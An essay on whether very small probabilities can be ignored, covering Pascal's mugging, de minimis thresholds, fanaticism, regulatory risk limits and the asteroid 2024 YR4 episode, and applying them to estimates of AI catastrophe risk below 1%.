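When expected loss is calculated by multiplying probability by loss, a large enough loss can make up for any probability, however small, as a trillion future people did for a one-in-a-million risk. Some philosophers and mathematicians think this method fails for very small probabilities, and that people may treat a small enough probability as zero. If they are right, and the cut-off is anywhere near 1%, someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe below 1% can ignore it without calculating the expected loss.

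### A coin game and a mugger

The idea goes back to a puzzle that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. In the standard version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Her expected winnings are

½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

and this sum has no limit. If she goes by expected winnings, she should pay any price to play once, although three times out of four she will win $4 or less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Gabriel Cramér and Nicolaus's cousin Daniel answered that extra money matters less to people the more they have. That works for dollars, but the puzzle comes back if the prizes keep their full value as they grow, as extra days of happy life might.

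Nicolaus instead answered that people must neglect cases with a very small probability, as quoted in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022). If the player ignores every result with a chance below 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 flips count, and the game is worth about $13.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun, so he asks a man called Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doubts him, and doubts him more as the promised sum grows. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life instead. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, which makes the expected gain 100 happy days. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, so he hands over the wallet.

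In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, the mugger promises a finite reward, and he can always promise a larger one if his victim thinks he is less likely to keep his word. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier version, described in EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger instead threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, which is closer to a warning about AI. Calling AI risk a "Pascal's mugging" suggests that the case for worrying about it rests entirely on the size of the threat, with no support from evidence.

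### Where people have drawn the line

The French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that probabilities below 1 in 10,000 be ignored. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 pays no attention to his chance of dying within 24 hours, which the mortality tables of the time put at about 1 in 10,190. The mathematician Condorcet chose a threshold of 1 in 144,768. Kosonen explains that this is the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which Condorcet thought nobody would worry about.

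The philosopher Bradley Monton sets a much lower threshold for ignoring a probability, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats a coin landing tails 50 times in a row as something that won't happen. Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people should discount very small probabilities to zero whatever is at stake. He thinks reasonable people can choose different thresholds, though a threshold of one in two would be irrational.

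| Chance | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (1 in 100) | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| 0.38% (1 in 263) | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | Ignored, just | Counts | Counts |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| The mugger's promise (1 in 10 quadrillion) | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

None of the three thresholds lets a person ignore a 1% chance, or the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2100. Even a 0.01% chance is only just small enough to ignore under Buffon's threshold. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2030, 0.0001%, is small enough to ignore under both Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but it covers only a few years. Monton's threshold is so low that Pascal would have to count even the mugger's offer if he found the mugger a little over five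 times as believable.

Another philosopher, Nicholas Smith, gives no numerical cut-off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that decision theorists already ignore outcomes with zero probability, and that nobody can be required to apply that rule with infinite precision, so in each decision there must be some positive probability small enough to ignore. Smith claims only that people *may* ignore it. His argument gives only weak support to a cut-off at 1%, though it doesn't rule one out. It relies on the claim that nobody can be expected to tell a minute chance from zero, and people about to board a plane can easily tell a 1% chance of a crash from zero.

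### Cutting a risk into pieces

Buffon's figure is the chance of dying in one day. At the same rate, his 56-year-old has about a 3.6% chance of dying within a year, which is high enough to justify making a will. Almost any danger can look negligible if it is measured over a short enough period. A 1% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly, is about 1 in 2.7 million a day, far below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's.

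Suppose a danger has a chance of just under 1 in 10,000 of killing everyone on any given day. Someone who applies Buffon's rule to each day's risk will never prepare for it, although the chance that it strikes by 2100 is about 93%.

Splitting a danger into its possible causes has the same effect. Suppose a forecaster accepts the 0.38% and splits it into 50 equally likely scenarios, each involving a particular kind of system and weapon. Each scenario then has a chance of 0.0076%, and she can ignore all 50. In the encyclopedia's extreme example, each possible order of a shuffled deck of cards has a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷. Anyone who ignored every outcome that unlikely would have to rule out every possible order, even though the deck must end up in one of them.

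One fix is to add up the risk from all the routes and days before comparing the total with the threshold, but someone must then decide how much to add up. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that there is no good way to decide. Suppose a new chemical gives each person exposed a one-in-a-million chance of dying. On a street of 50 people, the chance that someone dies is 1 in 20,000, so by Buffon's standard every street may ignore the risk, even though about 340 people would die across a country of 340 million.

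So the regulator should consider the whole country, including people not yet exposed, and other chemicals that may be approved later, because those risks add up too. Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that no ordinary person or agency can do this. People use a threshold mainly to avoid a full analysis, but applying this one properly takes more analysis than most decisions get. A later paper by Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, quotes the reply of two defenders, Aven and Seif, that the principle is still a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". It may well be, since it makes sense for an agency with 10,000 hazards on its list to start with the larger ones. But that is a rule for organising work, and an agency that uses it can return to a small risk whenever someone finds a cheap way to reduce it.

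Nicholas Smith partly answers the adding-up problem. His cut-off can differ from one decision to the next, so he doesn't have to ignore half a million one-in-a-million risks when they are taken together. But this means that nobody can use his principle to work out in advance which chances are small enough to ignore.

### Trades that go wrong

Lundgren and Stefánsson also consider small risks that can be avoided with no drawback. In their example, a committee is choosing between two paints for a playground. The paints are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will use the playground is below the threshold, a committee that ignores it must rate the paints as equally good, which is plainly wrong.

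A defender of ignoring small chances could still use them to break ties, but that would not help if the safer paint cost a cent more. Under Buffon's threshold, the committee would then save the cent and accept a chance of nearly 1 in 10,000 of giving a child cancer.

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs found a more general problem with Smith's principle. He showed that, combined with a consistency rule Smith also accepts, it sometimes leads people to take arbitrarily large risks for arbitrarily small rewards. A fixed threshold can create a similar problem. Suppose a woman ignores any chance of death below 1 in 10,000, so she accepts a risk just under that for one cent. If she agrees to take 10,000 such risks, she can earn at most $100 and has about a 63% chance of dying.

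Kosonen considers a "money pump", which she calls a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small chances. This is a series of trades that leaves a person certain to lose, although she agreed to each one. For example, a woman who uses Buffon's line prefers a lottery ticket with a 1-in-5,000 chance of winning $1 million to a single dollar. She doesn't have the ticket yet, but there is a 10% chance that she will be given it tomorrow. Her chance of winning the million is therefore 1 in 50,000, which she ignores, so today she pays a cent to swap her 10% chance of the ticket for a 10% chance of a dollar. If she gets the dollar tomorrow, the ticket would again give her a 1-in-5,000 chance of winning, so she pays another cent to swap back. Whatever happens, she is worse off than if she had refused both trades. She could avoid this by planning ahead, but then a chance she claims to ignore would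 affect what she does.

Some defenders of ignoring small risks have abandoned probability as the measure. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), Martin Smith (not the Smith cited above) proposes ignoring a risk if its outcome would be sufficiently abnormal, whatever its probability. Lundgren and Stefánsson gave three arguments against this in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (2023), and Smith has replied to them. Even if his replies succeed, his test would be hard to apply to AI, because the two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether an AI takeover would be a bizarre accident or the normal result of building something smarter than people.

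Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* also argues that evidence is usually too coarse to give a very unlikely outcome a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round down to zero. That seems right for the mugger, since nobody can tell a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion from one of 1 in 10 quintillion. The argument is much weaker for AI, where the evidence is coarse enough to allow 5% as well as 0.01%, so rounding down would mean assuming that the optimists are right.

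### The price of having no line

Rejecting every threshold also creates problems. Kosonen's essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares a charity that saves one person for certain with one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people in expectation, and many donors would choose it. But by the same calculation, they should also let one person die for a 1-in-10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ people. Philosophers call this view "fanaticism". It holds that for any good outcome and any probability above zero, a large enough reward at that probability is better than the good outcome for certain.

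In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas show how reasonable-looking steps can lead someone to accept a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. A woman has one year to live. The devil offers her a 99.9% chance of ten years, with immediate death otherwise, and she accepts. He then offers a 99.9% × 99.9% chance of a hundred years, and she accepts again, since she gets ten times as long for almost the same chance. After about 50,000 trades, she has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of an unimaginably long life. If she had stopped after ten trades, she would have had a 99% chance of ten billion years.

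She can respond in only three ways. She can refuse one of the trades, which means that at some point no reward, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in her chances. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and anyone with a threshold is timid in this way. She can accept the final ticket, which they call recklessness. Or she can deny that a series of improvements must leave her with something better than she started with. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of both attitudes. It would be too timid to run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shop, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark because your lottery ticket might win.

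Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism outright. One of his arguments uses a distant planet that nobody on Earth can affect, and small numbers can show how it works. On Earth, the safe option produces one happy life for certain, and the risky one has a 10.9% chance of producing ten. If the risky option would pay off, the planet has no happy lives. Otherwise it has one to nine, and each number has a 9.9% chance. Adding the happy lives on Earth and the planet together gives these chances.

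| Happy lives in total | 1 | Each number from 2 to 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 10.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Risky option | 9.9% | 9.9% | 10.9% |

The risky option is clearly better here, because it moves one percentage point of probability from "one life" to "ten lives" and changes nothing else. But what happens on a planet nobody can reach shouldn't affect a choice on Earth, so the risky option must also be better when considered alone. With a longer list of possible totals, the same reasoning works for a chance of one in a million or one in a quadrillion.

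The philosopher Jeffrey Russell found a weakness in the step about the planet. He showed that the general principle that distant places are irrelevant leads to a contradiction in games like Bernoulli's, whose possible prizes have no upper limit. Wilkinson can restrict the principle to places whose luck is independent of ours, and this version still leads to fanaticism. But money pumps can exploit fanatics too. A fanatic who has played Bernoulli's game always ends up with a finite prize, so she will always pay to exchange it for another round. If she foresees this, she will pay beforehand to be prevented from trading, although she could have kept her prize for free by refusing every offer.

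Putting a ceiling on how much any outcome can be worth can avoid fanaticism. Kosonen objects that, with a ceiling, saving some very large number of people for certain would be better than a nearly certain chance of saving any larger number. Lara Buchak, a philosopher who studies attitudes to risk, would start from the worst outcome and give the chance of doing better less weight than its probability, for example by squaring it. This makes an unlikely prize less attractive, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to ignore an unlikely disaster. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 99%, its square is about 98%, so the catastrophe gets a weight of nearly 2% instead of 1%.

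Nobody has found a rule for handling small probabilities that has no unattractive consequences, and Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive. The below-1% argument can be assessed without settling it. Fanaticism becomes alarming when the stakes have no upper limit, but the number of people alive is limited. A 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of killing all eight billion comes to less than a millionth of an expected death, so anyone who counts only living people would give up little to prevent it. A 0.38% chance comes to about 30 million expected deaths. That probability is above both Monton's and Condorcet's thresholds for ignoring small probabilities, so people who accept either threshold have to take it as seriously as people who accept none.

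Longtermists are in a different position. Kosonen cites a calculation by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in which 10¹⁴ people are still to be born. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving a million lives. An argument based on a 1-in-100-million chance of making a difference does need a defence against the charge of fanaticism.

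### The chance of making a difference

A person deciding what to do with her career or money has to consider both whether the catastrophe is likely enough to count and how likely she is to prevent it. Her chance of preventing it is far smaller than the chance that it happens.

Suppose the risk is 1%, and 10,000 researchers working together could remove a tenth of it. As a group, they have a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If each contributes equally, one researcher's whole career has a 1-in-10-million chance of making a difference to whether humanity survives, which Buffon and Condorcet would let her ignore. The comparison with Pascal's wallet is most persuasive here, and it doesn't depend on a low estimate of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were 20%, her chance of preventing it would still be only 1 in 500,000.

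Balfour (2021) turns this into a new mugging in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that somebody is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery that makes a certain ale is also working on vaccines and needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint of it. If any chance of saving humanity is worth acting on, Pascal must consider at every waking moment which of his actions is least likely to doom everyone.

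A common reply is that ordinary good citizens regularly act on chances this small. The EA Forum page argues that working to reduce existential risk is not fundamentally different from voting. Suppose one vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of 340 million people $100 better off. The vote will almost certainly change nothing, but its expected value to the country is $3,400, and few people would call casting it a case of Pascal's mugging.

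Greaves and MacAskill point out that people wear seat belts and helmets to guard against small chances of death, and nobody calls this fanatical. *Strong longtermism is subject to worries about fanaticism* replies that a driver's *lifetime* chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100, well above any sensible threshold for ignoring a risk. Wearing a belt on a 500-mile drive may then be part of a general habit that reduces a large risk, so it is weak evidence about whether someone should make big sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance. This is a good objection because the driver will make all her trips herself and can add up their risks, whereas a researcher has only one career.

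The researcher's case is closer to the voter's, and in both cases it matters what everyone else does. If all 10,000 researchers ignore their own 1-in-10-million chance of saving everyone, none of them does the work, and together they lose a 1-in-1,000 chance. The chemical example has the same structure, with 6.8 million streets in place of the researchers. Kosonen notes that a large enough "we" may be likely to make a difference even though no single member is, and she argues that ignoring small chances doesn't defeat longtermism.

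However, thinking as a group shows that somebody should do the work, but it doesn't show that one more person would help, since the 10,001st researcher may add almost nothing. It also can't justify buying the stranger a pint, because nobody has any reason to think that a thousand pints would do more than one. People do know how votes add up to a result, and the equivalent for AI safety research would be evidence that the work as a whole reduces the risk.

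Without evidence of that kind, the possible effects may cancel out, as Ord and colleagues said of the possibility that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) argues that Pascal can discount the mugger's reward if keeping his wallet might bring him many similar rewards that nobody has mentioned. A donor would be in the same position if she thought a safety project was exactly as likely to speed up dangerous AI as to prevent a disaster. She would not be if she had even modest evidence that the project helps more than it harms.

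A government setting the priority of the whole field acts for the group, so its chance of making a difference is much larger than any individual's. Shulman and Thornley assume that their package lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which gives it a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing one. A programme that removes a tenth of the superforecasters' 0.38% risk estimate has about a 1-in-2,600 chance of making a difference, which is also above Buffon's threshold. If the risk is only 0.01%, removing a tenth of it gives a chance of 1 in 100,000, which the government could ignore under Buffon's threshold but not under Condorcet's.

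## How regulators, insurers and asteroid watchers treat small chances

Unlike philosophers, safety regulators have to set a cut-off so that factory owners know how much risk is too much. Officials in several fields have written down their limits, and all those described below are under 1%.

| Field | What officials limit | Limit | Who pays to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplaces | A worker's risk of death | 1 in 1,000 a year | Employer |
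| British workplaces | Risk of death imposed on a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | Operator |
| British industrial sites | One accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year per site | Operator |
| US nuclear plants | A neighbour's added risk of death | 0.1% of the same risk from other causes | Plant owner |
| US airliners | Each kind of catastrophic system failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Manufacturer |
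| EU insurers | Losses larger than the insurer's own funds | 1 in 200 a year | Insurer's owners |

Companies usually pass some of these costs on to customers through prices.

### What the British limits require

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE treats risks in the top band as unacceptable whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. It calls a risk of death below one in a million a year "broadly acceptable" and usually asks for no further reduction. In the middle band, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

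Employers must take any reasonably practicable precaution even against risks below HSE's one-in-a-million line, so the line only resembles a de minimis threshold. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year. HSE still took enforcement action and publicised the need for yearly checks, because some landlords were endangering their tenants to save the cost of a simple inspection.

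HSE based its limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people on a political decision. Ministers had judged the risk from the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, to be just tolerable after improvements. The limit applies directly only to major industrial sites, and HSE warns that it may not be valid even for a burst dam.

HSE is stricter about new housing near chemical plants. It advises against most developments where a resident's risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, because refusing permission costs less than making an existing neighbourhood safer. The same reasoning would favour early precautions for AI, if they cost less before hospitals and power grids depend on it.

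HSE also accounts for risks that are split among many people. An employer could keep each worker's risk low by replacing the staff every few weeks, so HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical person who stays exposed for a fixed period. Staff turnover then doesn't change the estimate.

### Reactors, airliners and insurers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its safety goals in 1986 by comparing reactors with dangers people already face. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer. The prompt-death goal covers people within a mile of the site, and the cancer goal covers people within ten miles (Kadak, 2008, *Safety Goals Risk Informed Decision Making*).

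This 0.1% is a share of another risk, so the limit it sets is much lower than a 0.1% chance of death. If ordinary accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the goal allows reactor accidents to kill 1 in 2 million. The goals are not binding, but they shaped the guidelines that NRC staff use when considering whether to require upgrades to existing plants. The goals count only deaths near the plant, so they leave out the effects of evacuation and contaminated land, which caused most of the harm at Fukushima in 2011.

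Aviation regulators allow less risk as the possible damage grows. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) permits, per flight hour, roughly a 1-in-100,000 chance of a failure that might injure people, a 1-in-10-million chance of one that could kill a few people, and a 1-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic one, which normally destroys the aircraft.

The last number came from rough arithmetic. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde estimated that there was about one severe accident per million flight hours. They guessed that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so they allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred kinds of catastrophic failure and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion hours.

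The FAA requires a design in which no single failure can cause a catastrophe, even if the calculated probability is low, because the calculation is uncertain. Manufacturers also have to check whether failures that look independent share a cause, a possibility that the coin-toss argument about AI leaves out. If a manufacturer can't validate a critical assumption, the FAA asks for extra caution in the analysis or the design.

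Missing evidence therefore counts against the manufacturer. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. Much of the practical disagreement about small probabilities comes from this choice, because whoever has the burden of proof loses when nobody can produce a reliable estimate.

EU rules require an insurer to have enough funds of its own to absorb its losses over one year with 99.5% confidence (*Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, on the website of EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority). If the insurer's models are right, losses will exceed those funds in only one year in 200. The owners bear the cost, because they must leave money in the company that they could invest elsewhere.

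This rule gives a sceptic about AI risk more support than the others do. It doesn't require insurers to hold capital against losses expected less than once in 200 years, so in effect it has a cut-off at 0.5% a year. But when one insurer fails, other companies and the state survive to deal with the consequences. A risk of 0.5% a year also accumulates, so an insurer that stayed exactly at the limit would have about a 31% chance of exhausting its funds within 74 years.

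### Where 1% by 2100 falls on the British scale

The British limits apply to single years, so anyone who wants to compare them with a forecast for the century has to convert the forecast. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, and the yearly chance *p* never changes. Then

1 − (1 − p)⁷⁴ = 0.01

and *p* is about 0.000136, or 1 in 7,400. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers 78 years, because they gave it in 2022, and works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year. Since everyone dies in an extinction, these are also the yearly risks to each person.

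| Risk or limit | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| HSE limit for workers | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE limit for one accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 |
| Extinction, at 1% by 2100 | 1 in 7,400 |
| HSE limit for risks imposed on the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Extinction, at 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 |
| HSE usually advises against new housing above | 1 in 100,000 |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" level | 1 in a million |

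On this scale, a 1% chance of extinction exceeds the limit for the public. The superforecasters' figure is within that limit but about 50 times the broadly acceptable level, so whoever created the risk would have to reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. HSE would usually ask for nothing more if the chance of extinction by 2100 were below about 0.007%. An estimate "below 1%" could therefore fall in any of the three bands.

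A chance of 1 in 7,400 a year is within the higher limit for accidents with 50 deaths, but applying that limit to extinction would treat eight billion deaths as no worse than fifty. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction would be 1 in 800 billion a year. The criterion wasn't designed for extinction, so this figure is only a reason not to apply the 50-death limit unchanged. The superforecasters' 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, or about 1 in 3,600 a year, exceeds even the 50-death limit.

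The annual risk also depends on spreading the 1% evenly over time. If the whole 1% fell within one decade, the risk in that decade would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public.

The comparison has weaknesses because the 0.38% rests on judgement, whereas HSE can count deaths from gas or construction work, and engineers can test their models of a chemical plant against past accidents. If the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, nobody can use the 0.38% to show that AI meets or breaks the public limit.

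Many of the risks that HSE regulates are also voluntary or compensated. A builder gets a wage for dangerous work and can look for another job. People who live near a power station may not have chosen the risk, but they get electricity. AI could bring large benefits as well, but people who never use it would share the risk of extinction, which is a reason for a stricter limit.

HSE's approach also depends on knowing what precautions cost. An engineer can price a stronger storage tank and estimate how many deaths it would prevent. Nobody knows what it would cost to halve the risk from advanced AI, so the "as low as reasonably practicable" standard gives a developer little guidance beyond taking cheap, obvious precautions.

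### How astronomers handled asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers use the 1% figure officially. On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile detected an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that had passed the Earth two days earlier. Three monitoring centres soon calculated that it had a small chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032. The table shows how the estimate then changed.

| Date | Chance of impact | What people did |
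|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | About 0.05% | The centres compared results, and astronomers kept observing |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | Astronomers formally notified the UN and space agencies |
| 18 February | 3.1%, the peak | Observations continued |
| 20–21 February | Below 1% | Astronomers kept watching to confirm the fall |
| 23 February | 0.004% | They issued a final notification the next day |

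The International Asteroid Warning Network issued its January warning under a standing rule. Its *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) explains that the network issues one when an object more than about 10 metres wide has a chance of impact above 1%. 2024 YR4 was probably 40–90 metres wide, and an impact could have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The UN's space office passes such warnings to member states, and NASA also notifies other US agencies.

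The network also sent the warning to a group of space agencies that plans missions against asteroids. IFLScience's *Global Planetary Defense Protocols Now Active Following Potentially Hazardous Asteroid Discovery* reported that the group would meet in Vienna the following week and could advise hitting the asteroid with a spacecraft. According to Sky at Night Magazine, the group would begin to consider a spacecraft only if the chance of impact stayed above 1%.

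The estimate went up because the measurements got better. At first, astronomers knew only that in December 2032 the asteroid would be somewhere in a long strip of space that included the Earth. If the Earth takes up one part in 77 of that strip, and the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere in it, the chance of impact is 1.3%. As new observations shorten the strip, the Earth takes up a larger part of it, perhaps one in 32, and the chance rises to 3.1%. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. SpaceDaily (2025) published an explanation on 18 February that the figure would probably rise slightly and then fall rapidly to zero.

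The International Asteroid Warning Network's *Final Notification* (2025) put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at 1 in 26,000 and found no significant potential for an impact in the next century. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) still gave a 1.7% chance that it would hit the Moon, so astronomers kept observing it. The International Asteroid Warning Network's *2024 YR4* reports that NASA and its European counterpart reduced the chance of a lunar impact to zero in March 2026, after new data from the James Webb Space Telescope.

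Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 and the International Coordination*, a review for NASA, counts at least 63 observatories and other instruments and more than 500 published observations. Some of the telescopes were small and privately owned. Observing the asteroid cost far less than a mission to deflect it would have, and made such a mission unnecessary.

Astronomers tell governments about a danger when its chance reaches 1%. They had begun studying this one when its chance was about a twentieth of that. Richards and colleagues, who use asteroids as an example of a danger that deserves little money, are right that the response can be inexpensive. But it worked because people were watching while the chance was still far below 1%.

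AI would be much harder to handle this way. The three centres' first estimates for the asteroid were within 20% of one another, while estimates for AI differ by factors of thousands. Astronomers also knew the date of the possible impact, so they could tell how long it was safe to wait. Researchers who study dangerous AI abilities may have to build systems that have them, whereas watching an asteroid doesn't make it more dangerous. Testing and research are the closest equivalent to more telescope time, but the adversarial collaboration found no test question that seemed likely to settle the disagreement.

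### Treating 1% as certainty

The same figure has also been used to justify drastic action. In *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind describes US Vice President Dick Cheney's response in November 2001 to intelligence about Pakistani nuclear scientists and al-Qaeda. Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind argues that this thinking shaped later policy, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

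The doctrine can justify a response that does more harm than it can be expected to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would cause a loss of 1,000 units, and a war sure to prevent it would cause a loss of 200. If the attack is certain, the war is worth fighting. At a 1% chance, the expected loss from the attack is only 10 units, a twentieth of the loss from the war. Spending half a unit on better intelligence could still be sensible. Cheney treats a 1% chance as a certainty, and people who ignore a 1% chance of AI catastrophe treat it as zero, so in both cases the estimate no longer affects the decision.

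The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of mistake probability neglect. In a 2002 article with that title, he argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people react to how bad it is and give little weight to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which typical participants would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was losing $20, they would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance.

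In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein criticised Cheney's doctrine and pointed out that precautions can have worst cases of their own. A war may kill more people than the attack it was meant to prevent. His criticism applies equally to anyone who demands a halt to AI because of a 1% risk without considering what would be lost or what new dangers the halt might create. But it doesn't justify ignoring the 1%, because Sunstein wants officials to weigh probability and harm together, and he supports some extra precaution against catastrophes.

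### Numerical limits for advanced AI

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by the AI governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, considers whether AI should have limits like those for factories and aircraft, and compares two kinds. A risk threshold is the level above which a risk is unacceptable. One might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is an ability that makes a model too dangerous without further safeguards, such as being able to give a beginner real help with a biological weapon.

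Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds are better than capability thresholds in principle but too hard to apply reliably for now. They advise companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose capability thresholds, and base most decisions on those thresholds. They would like regulators to eventually set the acceptable level of risk, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies.

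Suppose a regulator allows an AI model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills thousands. If ten groups a year attempt such an attack, the limit works out to an added chance of success of about 1 in 100,000 per attempt. No experiment could measure such a small change. A company can test whether beginners complete a difficult laboratory step more often with the model's help, but someone still has to guess how that result relates to the limit.

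Regulators would also have to divide up any overall limit, as the British officials did for Concorde. If society accepted a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of an AI catastrophe and there were ten leading developers, equal shares would allow each a yearly risk of only about 1 in 100,000.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced system before they build it. He compared this with the calculations physicists made before the first nuclear test in 1945, when some had feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But AI developers have no theory comparable to the physicists' equations for nuclear reactions.

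AI companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to define the level at which severe risks would become intolerable, but they didn't agree on a number. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "High" and "Critical" levels of capability, and Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels". Neither company's framework sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

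Lawmakers and officials have also avoided putting a number on the acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe. Developers following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, must define levels of risk and explain which they would accept. A California law in force since January 2026 covers "catastrophic" risks, meaning that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. HSE's limit for industrial accidents also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year, while the California law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable before its design can be approved, but an AI developer can comply with the European code and the California law without stating how likely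 it thinks a catastrophe is.

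## What sets priority besides probability and stakes

Limits like HSE's help an official decide whether a risk is too high, but not which of two risks to work on when she can afford only one. That choice depends on how much difference her spending would make to each.

Suppose one danger has a 5% chance of killing everyone and another has a 0.5% chance. Suppose also that the same budget could reduce either the first chance to 4.95% or the second to 0.25%.

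| Danger | Chance now | Chance after spending | Cut in percentage points | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 5% | 4.95% | 0.05 | 4 million |
| Smaller | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25 | 20 million |

The 0.5% danger should come first, although the 5% danger is ten times as likely. The 5% danger would come first if the budget could remove more than a twentieth of it, or if halving the 0.5% danger cost more than five times as much. AI could be either danger. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of killing everyone can rank it below pandemics if she thinks research on it barely helps, and someone who gives it 0.5% can rank it first.

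### How much money the field already has

People tend to fund the best projects first, so the next dollar usually does less than the last one. A common simplification is that each doubling of spending on a problem removes the same amount of risk. Under this assumption, the next dollar does half as much good each time total spending doubles.

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. If its spending is typical of the field, the doubling rule implies that a dollar in 2026 does about a sixth as much as it did in 2024. Coefficient Giving alone is now giving at the maximum pace of Shulman and Thornley's package, which allowed up to $10 billion for AI safety over a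 decade.

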